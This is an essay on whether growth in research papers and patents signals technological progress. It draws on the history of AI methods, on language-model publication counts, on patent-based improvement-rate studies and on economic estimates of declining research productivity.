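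Nanotechnology includes batteries, coatings and drugs, and no single measure covers performance in all of them, so it is fairer to compare paper growth with progress one application at a time. *Better nanoscience through open, collaborative, and critical discussions* (2024) describes research on graphene in electrocatalysts, the materials that speed up reactions in devices such as fuel cells, as a bubble that produced thousands of articles with no improvement in technological performance. Batteries may turn out better. Wang and colleagues found that the fastest-rising terms in papers from 2013 to 2017 mainly concerned energy applications and two-dimensional materials, including improvements to lithium-ion batteries, an old technology. The list included few devices outside energy, few biological applications, and none of the molecular machines that had made the name "nanotechnology" famous.

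## Expert systems and neural networks: paper counts before and after breakthroughs

Nanotechnology has few breakthroughs that people agree on and can date, so it is hard to say whether its papers multiplied before or after the technology improved. This is easier to check in AI, because the field moved from one approach to another between the 1980s and 2020 and its main technical results have known dates. We can also compare the forecasts someone could have made from a chart of AI papers in 1990, 2005 or 2012 with what happened next.

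In the 1980s, the commercially successful approach was the expert system, a program built from handwritten rules such as "if the engine turns over but will not start, check the fuel". A neural network learns from examples. It turns an input into an output through layers of weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights to bring its outputs closer to the right answers. *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018) compares today's enthusiasm and business interest in machine learning with the excitement over expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. That excitement faded, and neural networks now underlie all the leading AI models.

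### What the studies counted

Three studies cover long enough periods to be useful, but none of them gives a yearly count of papers on expert systems.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) sorted 95,840 papers by keyword. About 61% were on learning systems, 22% on robotics and 12% on symbolic systems, which include expert systems. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), written for MIT Technology Review, tracked the words in arXiv abstracts. *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, 2018) measured each subject's share of the field.

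| Study | Source | Years | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and colleagues | Journal articles and books in Web of Science | 1990–2015 | Number of papers in each group |
| Hao | The "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv | 1993–2018 | Word frequencies, and share of papers naming a method |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI | 1997–2017 | Share of papers on each subject |
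| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | AI Topics, an archive of papers, news and blog posts | 1970–2017 | Share of documents on each subject |

Expert systems are among the six most prominent techniques in the AI Topics archive. A technique's share of the papers in an archive can fall while the number of papers about it rises.

Cockburn and colleagues' keyword lists have odd omissions and inclusions. The symbolic list lacks both "expert system" and "knowledge-based system", but it includes "pattern recognition" and "natural language processing", subjects that relied largely on machine learning by the 2000s. The learning list includes the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols. They also dropped papers that matched more than one group. "Computer vision" is on the robotics list, so a paper on neural networks for computer vision could match two groups and be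 dropped. They lost only about 2% of their papers this way, but neural networks had their 2012 breakthrough in computer vision.

### What an observer would have predicted

According to Bobrow (1993), in *Artificial intelligence in perspective*, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* grew from 300 pages in 1970 to almost 2,400 in 1991, doubling in size every seven years. Extending that trend would have predicted continued growth in a field then dominated by rule-based methods. But by 1990 companies were already losing interest, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems had collapsed in 1987. Hao explains that builders needed far too many rules before a system could do anything useful, which raised costs and slowed projects.

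Neural networks would have been hard to pick out from paper counts around 1990. Researchers had popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, in 1986. But in Cockburn and colleagues' data, learning, robotics and symbolic systems each had fewer than 100 papers a year in 1990. Even those counts are doubtful, because Web of Science expanded in 1991, and its count of nanotechnology papers tripled that year. One sign of interest was *The Neural Net of Neural Network Research* (van Raan and Tijssen, 1993), which used the field to test whether maps of a literature give readers any extra information. The lasting boom in neural networks began about twenty years later.

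By 2005, an observer could have seen that learning was beating hand-written rules. The twelve subjects Cockburn and colleagues list separately had about 6,800 learning papers and 1,500 symbolic ones in 2004–2006. Hao's word counts show the same shift, with "logic", "rule" and "constraint" declining and "data" and "network" rising.

The counts were much less helpful for choosing between learning methods. Neural networks had been competing with Bayesian networks, evolutionary algorithms and support vector machines, and Hao names support vector machines as the leading technique of the 2000s. A forecast based on popularity would have pointed to support vector machines, although two neural network designs that later mattered a great deal were already in print. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, date from the late 1980s. Long short-term memory (LSTM),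 a network that can carry information through a long sequence such as a sentence, dates from 1997. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute the rapid adoption of LSTM in the 2010s to more powerful computers, and a count of papers in 2005 could not have shown that the obstacle was computing power.

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by more than 10 percentage points. They used deep learning, meaning a neural network with many layers. Cockburn and colleagues found that learning papers had begun to pull away from the other groups after 2009, but the following totals, added up from their figures, make it doubtful that the volume of papers led the breakthrough by three years.

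| Papers | 2004–2006 | 2013–2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, in computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% |
| Learning, in eleven other subjects | 2,903 | 5,092 | 75% |
| Symbolic, in computer science | 827 | 1,125 | 36% |
| Symbolic, in eleven other subjects | 673 | 873 | 30% |

In computer science, where the breakthrough happened, papers on learning methods grew by less than 2% a year, more slowly than papers on symbolic methods or science as a whole. Most of the growth was in subjects such as neuroscience, biology and medicine, where researchers were applying learning methods of every kind, so their papers are poor evidence that anyone anticipated the deep learning breakthrough.

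The figure for computer science is probably low because Cockburn and colleagues counted journal articles and books, while deep learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The Toronto group's paper, for example, was a conference paper. The data also stop in September 2015, so the count for the later period may be up to 8% too low. In Hao's data, the share of abstracts that mention neural networks rose sharply after 2012.

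Drawing on the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, Hao also argued that the era of deep learning might soon end, because a different technique had reigned in each decade since the 1950s. Nearly eight years later, deep learning is more dominant than ever. Hao's article doesn't mention the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had warned readers not to use their charts for forecasting, because some trends peak once and others come back.

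### Language models: a slowdown that misled

Language models, which learn to predict text, show the same problem with better data. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a commercial AI model instead of a keyword search to identify papers on large language models, according to its *New features*. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that researchers published more than 130,000 English-language articles on the subject between 2019 and 2024, and that the field grew by 886% over that period. That is nearly a tenfold increase, or about 58% a year.

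Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a yearly breakdown in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, which covers 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences. They used a small language model to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was about language models. They report no test of its accuracy, so the totals are less certain than they look.

| Year | Language-model papers | Growth |
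|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 84% |

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which was far larger than earlier language models and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Growth in papers then slowed for two years. The yearly count rose by 602 papers in 2020, 490 in 2021 and 432 in 2022, the pattern of an S-curve past its midpoint. A logistic curve through the counts for those three years has a ceiling of about 2,700 papers a year and predicts about 2,500 for 2024, when the actual count was 7,109.

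OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the growth rate of paper counts more than tripled the following year. The earlier ceiling reflected how many people were interested at the time, so an analyst would have been wrong to treat it as a property of the subject. A free product that anyone could try increased that interest within months.

Some of the growth in papers about language models evidently came from the many researchers who switched from other methods. Natural language processing, the larger field that studies how computers handle language, grew by only 99% between 2018 and 2023, according to ETO. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of papers about language models in arXiv's language section rose from 29% in 2018–2022 to 55% in the first eight months of 2023. *LLLMs* (2025), using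 a different classifier, puts the share at around 80% by early 2025, so switching cannot add much more growth in that section.

The number of papers using a term can grow faster than research on the subject it names. Buntz (2024), in *Infographics*, searched Scopus for "generative AI" and found 4 papers from 2019 and 4,821 from the first eleven months of 2024. Researchers were already building programs that generate text and images in 2019, so much of that 1,200-fold rise comes from wider use of the term.

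Charts of paper counts often have breakthroughs marked on them, and the marks can be wrong. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) attributes a surge in papers in 2018 to AraBERT, a language model for Arabic. But it cites the AraBERT paper as a 2020 publication, so the model cannot have caused the surge.

### Why the papers come later

The next table compares the dates of the technical results with what the paper counts did.

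| Event | Date | Paper counts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial decline of expert systems | Late 1980s | Journal still growing in 1991; rule-related words fade by the early 2000s | Lagged by roughly a decade |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | The series start too late | Unknown |
| Convolutional networks and LSTM | Late 1980s and 1997 | Neural networks one method among several until 2012 | Missed for over a decade |
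| ImageNet result | 2012 | Neural networks' share of abstracts climbs afterwards | Lagged |
| Transformer | 2017 | 503 language-model papers in 2019, 1,105 in 2020 | Lagged by two to three years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Growth slows until 2022, then jumps | Missed until ChatGPT |

Part of the delay is the time research takes. If a researcher needs six months to learn a new method, nine months to do a project with it and six months to get the paper through review, the paper appears almost two years after the result that inspired it.

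Paper counts rise after a breakthrough mainly because many of the people who will write the papers are not yet in the field. Movva and colleagues checked whether the first author of each language-model paper on arXiv had ever co-authored a paper in arXiv's language section. In 2022, 41% had not, and in 2023 the share was about 50%. It had last been that high in 2018, when an earlier generation of language models, including Google's BERT, began to prove useful. Between those peaks it stayed level or fell, even though GPT-3 came out during that time. Newcomers seem to enter the field once there is a success they can see and use.

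If the 90% rise that Xia and colleagues measured for 2023 also applied to the arXiv papers, the number of papers by newcomers would have grown by about 130% and the number by experienced authors by about 63%. Newcomers would have supplied roughly three fifths of the increase. Some newcomers may have been new to arXiv rather than to the field, but 57% had already posted papers there in other fields, such as computer vision, software engineering or security.

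Movva and colleagues found that newcomers mostly use language models in their home fields, while experienced authors write more about how the models work and how to evaluate them. In arXiv's section on computers and society, the share of papers about language models rose from 0.8% before 2023 to 16% in 2023. Most of the growth in learning papers after 2009 likewise came from outside computer science. Such a surge is good evidence that a method is spreading, but weak evidence of how fast the method is improving. The share of language-model papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which had done much of the early work, fell from 19.3% to 13.0% in 2023.

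The pattern across countries is similar but less certain. According to ETO, language-model papers grew from 2019 to 2024 by 288% in the United States, where OpenAI and Google had built the best-known models, by 691% in China and by 1,079% in India. The United States started from a higher base, which makes fast percentage growth harder. These rates are also probably too low, because the database doesn't record where some authors work. The world total grew by 886%, more than in nine of the ten countries with the most papers, and at least 47,000 papers have no listed author from any of the ten, though some of those come from other countries.

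### When researchers avoided the name

A field's paper count can also fall because researchers stop using its name. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters. After the second, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence", which had become associated with broken promises, and described their work as machine learning, pattern recognition or computational intelligence.

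When researchers stop using a field's name, a count of papers that use it can fall even as the work grows, which is the reverse of the effect of relabelling. Suppose the work grows by 8% a year. If the share of papers that use the name falls by 10% a year, a search for the name will find 2.8% fewer papers each year (1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972). If the name comes back into fashion and the share rises by 10% a year, the search will find 18.8% more each year. A chart of these counts would show a decline and then a boom, although the work grew at the same rate throughout.

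None of the three long-run studies measured how many papers stopped using the name "artificial intelligence", but they show how a count can leave out researchers who worked under other names. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used AAAI and IJCAI, which both have "artificial intelligence" in their full names. They left out two major machine learning conferences, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS), because their data source had no subject keywords for them. The Toronto group presented its ImageNet result at NIPS. Hao's data came from arXiv's AI section, which excludes papers filed only under machine learning or computer vision.

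The name "artificial intelligence" has since returned, and Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) point out in *Neurons spike back* that it is now used for deep learning, although deep learning doesn't descend straightforwardly from that field. Symbolic researchers had long "mocked and ostracized" the people who worked on neural networks. A search for "artificial intelligence" would therefore have found mostly symbolic research in the 1990s, but now finds mostly work on neural networks.

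### Small fields that later won

The history suggests that an observer in 2005 should not have ignored neural networks for being unfashionable, because a small group was still working on them. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation in the 1980s, published an influential method for training deeper networks in 2006, and led the group that won ImageNet in 2012. Cockburn and colleagues report that interest in learning methods came and went in the United States but grew slowly and steadily elsewhere, notably in Canada, where Hinton worked. American researchers caught up only around 2013. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had a similar history. Domingos told Hao that other machine learning researchers used to make fun of it. It became more popular after AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind had trained partly in this way, began to beat professional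 players at the board game Go in 2015.

Learning papers already outnumbered symbolic ones by more than four to one in 2004–2006, but many of them probably used simple neural networks as a statistical tool in chemistry, physics or engineering. Only a tiny share came from people trying to train networks with many layers, and a keyword count could not separate those papers from the rest. An analyst would have needed a finer classifier, and would have had to know in advance that the number of layers mattered.

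In hindsight, we also remember the small groups that turned out to be right and forget the ones that worked just as stubbornly on ideas that failed. If two of a field's fifty neglected lines of research later succeed, a line picked at random has a 96% chance of failing. A low paper count is only weak evidence against an idea, but it isn't evidence in its favour.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the counts. Charts of popularity tend to reinforce whatever is already dominant, so funders could use them to find important subjects that have fallen out of fashion and keep some work going there, in case the dominant approach stalls. This would have been cheap for neural networks, since a few groups with steady support were enough to continue the research until there was sufficient computing power and data.

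## Technologies with measured improvement: do more patents and papers mean faster progress?

Expert systems and neural networks are only two cases, both from the same field, and they are well known because of how they turned out. A broader test is to compare many technologies for which engineers have recorded performance over decades and see whether those with more research improved faster. The widest studies of this kind use counts of patents instead of papers.

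### How fast 28 technologies improved

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared 28 technologies, including computer chips, solar panels, genome sequencing and milling machines. For each one they used a measure of performance that matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fitted an exponential curve to its values over time:

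q(t) = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance and k is the improvement rate. The average rate was 0.23, so performance doubled about every three years. Performance took 23 years to double for the slowest technology, at a rate of 0.03, and about 13 months for the fastest, at 0.65. In the 2014 doctoral thesis behind this work, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson gives rates of about 0.36 for Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years) and 0.034 for the energy that batteries store per kilogram.

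They then had to decide which patents belonged to each technology. Keyword searches are unreliable for this, so they used patent classes instead. Examiners filed each US patent under both an American and an international classification system, and a patent counted as a milling machine patent, for example, only if it was in both American class 409 and international class B23C. The resulting sets range from 154 to 149,491 patents, all issued in the US from January 1976 to July 2013.

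The table gives the correlation between the improvement rate and several features of these patent sets. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.

| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with improvement rate | p-value |
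|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of their citations that go to scientific papers | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average number of later patents citing them | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average number of citations in the first three years | 0.76 | 0.000003 |

Benson and Magee were surprised to find no statistically significant relationship between a technology's number of patents and its improvement rate. The measured correlation was 0.33, but with a sample of only 28 technologies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.63, so the study does not rule out a moderately strong relationship. The patent counts are also extremely uneven, so a few technologies with very many patents, such as integrated circuits, have a lot of influence on a correlation calculated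 from raw totals.

A more basic reason not to expect much from the total is that about 90% of the patents cited by a technology's patents belong to other technologies. Benson and Magee suggest that inventions from every field are available to everyone, and that some technologies are better able to turn them into improvements. Transistors, for example, work better when engineers make them smaller, unlike many other devices.

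The total number of patents measures size, though, while publication curves show growth. The feature in the table closest to growth is the average publication year. If a technology's patents had come out at a constant rate over the whole period, the average would be 1994.8, the lowest value in the data. Steady growth of about 5.5% a year would put it at 2000.7, the mean for the 28 technologies, and growth of about 15% a year would put it at 2006.7, the highest value. The correlation of 0.54 therefore suggests that technologies whose patent counts grew faster also tended to improve faster.

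That is some support for reading a growth curve as a sign of progress, but the cause could run the other way, since fast improvement attracts inventors and money. Benson and Magee also point to a selection effect. A new technology has to improve faster than established ones to be worth developing, so the young technologies that survive long enough to have many patents are mostly ones that improve quickly.

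### Reliance on science and early citations

The share of a patent set's citations that go to scientific literature is the feature most closely related to papers. In genome sequencing, 93% of patents cite at least one paper, compared with only 16% of patents on transmitting electrical information. Benson and Magee found no detectable relationship between the share of citations to scientific literature and a technology's improvement rate. They thought this was odd, so they repeated the test on the 100 most cited patents in each technology and found a correlation of −0.03.

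The study doesn't conclude that science is useless to technology. Price argued that science reaches technology mostly through the education of inventors and with long delays, which patent citations would not record. In other cases, the same people wrote the papers and the patents without citing one in the other. The study didn't count papers, so it cannot show whether a technology with a fast-growing literature improves faster.

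The best predictor was the average number of citations that a technology's patents received in their first three years, which combines how much later inventors used the patents with how soon they did so. On its own it explained more than half of the variation in improvement rates, and adding the average publication year raised the figure to 64%. Benson and Magee randomly split the technologies into two groups of 14, ten times, and the correlation varied little between groups. It also held up when they used only patents from earlier periods, up to 12 years before the end of the data. But these checks all reuse the same 28 technologies, and the measure was the best of ten they tried, so a new set of technologies would probably give a somewhat weaker correlation.

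Some technologies probably have inventions that are quick to build on, which leads to both early citations and faster improvement, so the citations themselves are unlikely to cause the improvement. An analyst of AI research could similarly measure how soon papers are cited instead of counting papers, but the correlation found for patents may not hold for papers.

### From 28 technologies to 1,757

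Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended this approach to 97% of US patents. They treated each overlap between the two classification systems as a technology if it contained enough patents, which gave them 1,757 technologies.

They could not measure performance for so many technologies, so they estimated it from how central each technology's patents are, meaning roughly how many chains of citations pass through them. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides the data that link centrality to measured improvement. The estimated rates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages client-server networks. Most of the fastest technologies are software. The number of patents in a technology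 made little difference to its estimated rate.

That last finding is weaker than it looks. The rates are calculated from centrality, not measured performance, so the finding shows only that centrality depends little on the size of a patent set. Engineers have measured improvement for only about 30 technologies, which hold less than 15% of patents. Singh and colleagues estimate the highest rates in software, where they acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance. Their top estimate is also more than three times the fastest rate in Benson and Magee's data, so it depends on the relationship between centrality and improvement holding far outside the range where anyone has checked it.

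Patents are also an imperfect substitute for papers. Clancy concludes in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* that fewer than half of inventions get a patent, and that large firms patent more of theirs. Many patents are worth little. Owners let almost 60% of the patents granted in the United States in 1994 lapse before the end of their term to avoid the renewal fees. Papers have no renewal fees that would help show which ones their authors still value. Clancy finds that raw patent counts are generally a weak predictor of other measures of innovation, and that counts weighted by citations or estimated value do better. This fits the results for the 28 technologies.

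### Effort and productivity

The studies above compare technologies with each other. Economists have mostly asked a different question, which is how much research it takes to keep one technology improving at the same pace. They use the equation

rate of progress = research effort × research productivity

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year. Ten years later, it takes 2,000 researchers to achieve the same 10%, so research productivity has halved. If each researcher writes as many papers as before, annual paper output has doubled, growing about 7% a year, but the technology is improving no faster. The extra researchers still mattered, because without them progress would have slowed to 5% a year.

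Moore's law is the standard real example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year throughout, so by the equation, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

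In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues counted researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the "effective" number of researchers, which is the number that the money could have hired. A company that spends $20 million on research when a researcher earns $20,000 counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment.

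The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts as chip research, and ranges from 8 to 26 under stricter and looser definitions. If only Intel's spending is counted, the factor is 347, because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Any narrowly defined subject that starts small will show this kind of growth, whether the analyst counts money, people or papers.

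Crops show a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year on average from 1960, while spending on corn seed research, adjusted for wages, rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. The increase is 5.3-fold if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. On this broader measure, cotton was an exception, as its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year.

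### Paper counts as a measure of effort

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues could not find data on research spending by disease, so they counted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They stress that they used papers as a measure of effort, where other studies had used them as a measure of results. They measured progress by the years of life saved as death rates fell. They did the calculation once with all papers on a disease and once with only those that reported clinical trials.

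| Disease | Period | Rise in papers | Fall in productivity, by papers | Rise in trials | Fall in productivity, by trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Productivity fell in every row, but for cancer as a whole the size of the fall depends almost entirely on which papers are counted. The 1.2-fold fall is only about 0.6% a year. Papers on cancer grew by 4% a year, and if one percentage point of that came from PubMed covering more journals, or from authors splitting their work into more papers, true productivity rose slightly. An inflated paper count overstates progress when papers are used to measure results, and understates productivity when they are used to measure effort.

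The productivity of cancer research, measured as years of life saved per published trial, rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

### What growth in effort implies for progress

Productivity could be falling because each improvement makes the next one harder, or because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a more general equation, due to the economist Charles Jones, that separates the two:

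growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder as the technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers at a given moment, and it is below 1 if they duplicate work.

If the technology improves at a constant rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant too. The drag from A must then cancel the push from I, which requires β × (growth of A) = λ × (growth of I). In the long run, therefore,

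growth of the technology = (λ / β) × growth of effort

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and estimate β for each case. The next table uses their estimates, and one by Erdil and colleagues for the chess program Stockfish, to show the long-run progress expected if effort grew by 10% a year.

| Technology | λ / β | Yearly progress if effort grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 5 | about 50% |
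| Efficiency of the Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | about 8% |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 0.3 | about 3% |
| Corn yields | 0.14 to 0.22 | about 1.4% to 2.2% |

Technologies with the same growth in research improve at anywhere from 1.4% to 50% a year. Chips are the usual example of falling research productivity, yet they have by far the highest return on growth in research effort. Their productivity fell fast because so many researchers joined the field. These differences in return may also help explain why Benson and Magee found so little relationship between the number of patents and the rate of improvement. If technologies differ this much in their response to research, the amount of research will be a poor guide to which improves fastest.

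All of this assumes that effort drives progress, which is surprisingly hard to show from the data. Erdil and colleagues tested the assumption on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose fairly smoothly, and their logarithms had a correlation of 0.974. When two series move together that closely, it is almost impossible to separate the effect of one from a general upward trend. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data hold about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. They could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, meaning that extra researchers made no difference. They say that anyone who believes the growth in researchers drove US productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

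If papers and performance have both risen steadily for twenty years, they will be highly correlated whether or not the research caused the improvement. Most publication growth curves have this problem. Benson compared performance with several measures of effort and concluded that time alone was the best basis for a trend. Singh and colleagues cite later work in which technologies kept improving exponentially even though their patents were not growing exponentially. This seems to conflict with the finding that steady progress requires more and more research, though patents may miss much of the growth in effort.

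### Machine learning benchmarks

AI should be a good place to apply the equation because it has many performance measures and a large literature. Tamay Besiroglu applied it to 93 machine-learning benchmarks in a 2020 master's thesis, which Clancy describes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Of these benchmarks, 56 were for computer vision and the rest were for language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items). Besiroglu measured progress by the improvement in the best scores, and effort by the number of different authors who published on each subject in Web of Science or on arXiv, then used a statistical model to estimate how productivity had changed.

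In computer vision, the number of authors grew roughly tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up. So by the simple equation, each researcher contributed about a tenth as much to the rate of progress as before. The other two subjects showed the same pattern.

The size of the fall in productivity is uncertain for several reasons. One is that the count of authors depends on the database used, and computer science papers multiplied much faster on arXiv than in DBLP. If authors grew about as fast as papers and progress was steady, productivity would appear to fall 12-fold between 2010 and 2023 in arXiv data, and by half in DBLP data. Besiroglu's use of Web of Science alongside arXiv should help, since it includes some researchers who were publishing before they used arXiv, but Web of Science covers conference papers poorly.

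Benchmark scores can also give a misleading picture of the rate of progress. Suppose a program's accuracy on a test goes from 90% to 95% one year and to 97.5% the next. Progress seems to have slowed by about half if we measure accuracy, which rose by 5.6% and then by 2.6%, but it is steady if we measure the error rate, which halved both times. The choice of measure matters more as scores approach 100%, and *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that this happens quickly on many AI benchmarks. It also found that gains tend to come in unpredictable bursts, so a few years of data may include a burst or miss one. Once scores on a test are close to 100%, researchers move on to harder tests, and the progress they make there does not show up in the old series.

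The Stockfish estimate avoids some of these problems. The program is open source, and its developers test proposed changes on a shared system, so the number of tests a day directly measures effort. Progress is measured as the fall in the computing power the program needs to play at a given strength. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024, including a sudden jump in 2020, when the program adopted a small neural network.

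Effort grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so dividing the second by the first gives a λ/β of 2.4. The full statistical model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division works only when both series have been growing steadily for a long time, and here its result is almost three times too high. The difference matters for forecasts about AI systems doing research themselves, because in simple models their improvements feed on each other and accelerate only if λ/β is above 1. However, these estimates come from one chess program, and a test run on a volunteer's computer is very different from a year of a researcher's work.

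Author counts have become an even worse measure of effort in AI since Besiroglu's thesis, because so much of the money now goes on computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals overstate research spending because they include the computing used to run models for customers, but the rest should count as research effort.

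Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff, at $500,000 each, and $4 billion on computing for experiments. It employs 2,000 researchers, but by the method of Bloom and colleagues it has 10,000 effective researchers. If it quadruples its computing the next year and hires nobody, that number rises to 34,000. An author count would show no growth in effort, so if the company's models improved faster that year, its researchers would seem to have become more productive. Measured by effective researchers, productivity would be much lower. Whether AI research appears to be becoming less productive currently depends heavily on whether computing counts as effort.

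### Is the fall in productivity real?

Much of the argument over Bloom and colleagues' results is about what should count as constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues call productivity constant if the same number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage each year. Critics reply that the same number of researchers should be expected to add the same absolute amount each year.

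*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, uses corn to illustrate the difference between measuring progress in absolute and percentage terms. American yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. As yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre towards 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, but did not fall when measured by bushels gained.

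Whether chip researchers became more or less productive depends on how progress is measured. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, so by the end engineers were adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as at the start. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose about 165,000-fold. If progress is instead measured as percentage growth in density, productivity per researcher fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

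Both standards are valid, but they suit different questions. Economic growth models need percentage growth, and people expect it from computers. But the choice of standard cannot account for all the evidence of falling research productivity. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used absolute gains, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line for more than a century, and productivity still fell. It also fell for new drugs, because the number that American regulators approved each year showed little trend while the research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. The evidence on corn is less clear. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research effort on corn rose at least 5.3-fold from 1969 to 2009, which is hard to reconcile with roughly constant agricultural research, although the two figures cover different years and different kinds of research.

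Another objection is that the measures miss much of what researchers are trying to do. Chip designers also work on saving energy, and plant breeders on resistance to drought and pests. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it fully explains the measured fall in research productivity. If chip research were still as productive as in 1970, the share of it aimed at density must have fallen from 100% to about 5%. Clancy's review also discusses an argument by Guzey and Rischel that most progress comes from inventing new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses, so studies of one technology at a time will always find diminishing returns. The medical figures are less open to this objection because they include gains from new kinds of treatment as well as from better versions of old ones.

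More recent evidence challenges the explanation that ideas have become harder to find. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes findings by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who compared patents with research spending at American firms in April 2025. The average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by 50% since 1977, but the data vary too much to be sure they rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, has tripled. On this view, firms invent as well as ever, but the economy has become worse at turning inventions into growth because more productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones.

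This is a serious challenge to the figures for the whole economy. It explains much less about chips, where progress is measured by the number of transistors on a chip, not by how well the chips sell. It also relies on patents meaning the same thing in 1977 as they do now, but Clancy notes that legal changes in the 1980s may have made patenting more attractive to every firm.

Paper counts can be similarly reassuring, because papers per author hardly changed over the twentieth century. If each paper is a unit of results, scientists are as productive as ever. But Bloom and colleagues used papers to measure research effort on cancer, and by that measure the rising number of papers is a sign that each gain now takes more work.

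## Forecasting which research topics will grow

Funders and governments want to know which research topics will grow next, whether paper counts measure results or effort. Early data on a single topic cannot show whether it will keep growing, so the most systematic forecasters compare thousands of topics and pick the small share most likely to surge. Because they make many predictions, anyone with later data can measure how often they were right.

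### A benchmark borrowed from the weather

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017. IARPA (2011) wanted automated methods for spotting emerging technologies around the world from published papers and patents. According to the programme's archived web page, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, experts were doing this work slowly and at great expense, with little systematic checking against what happened later.

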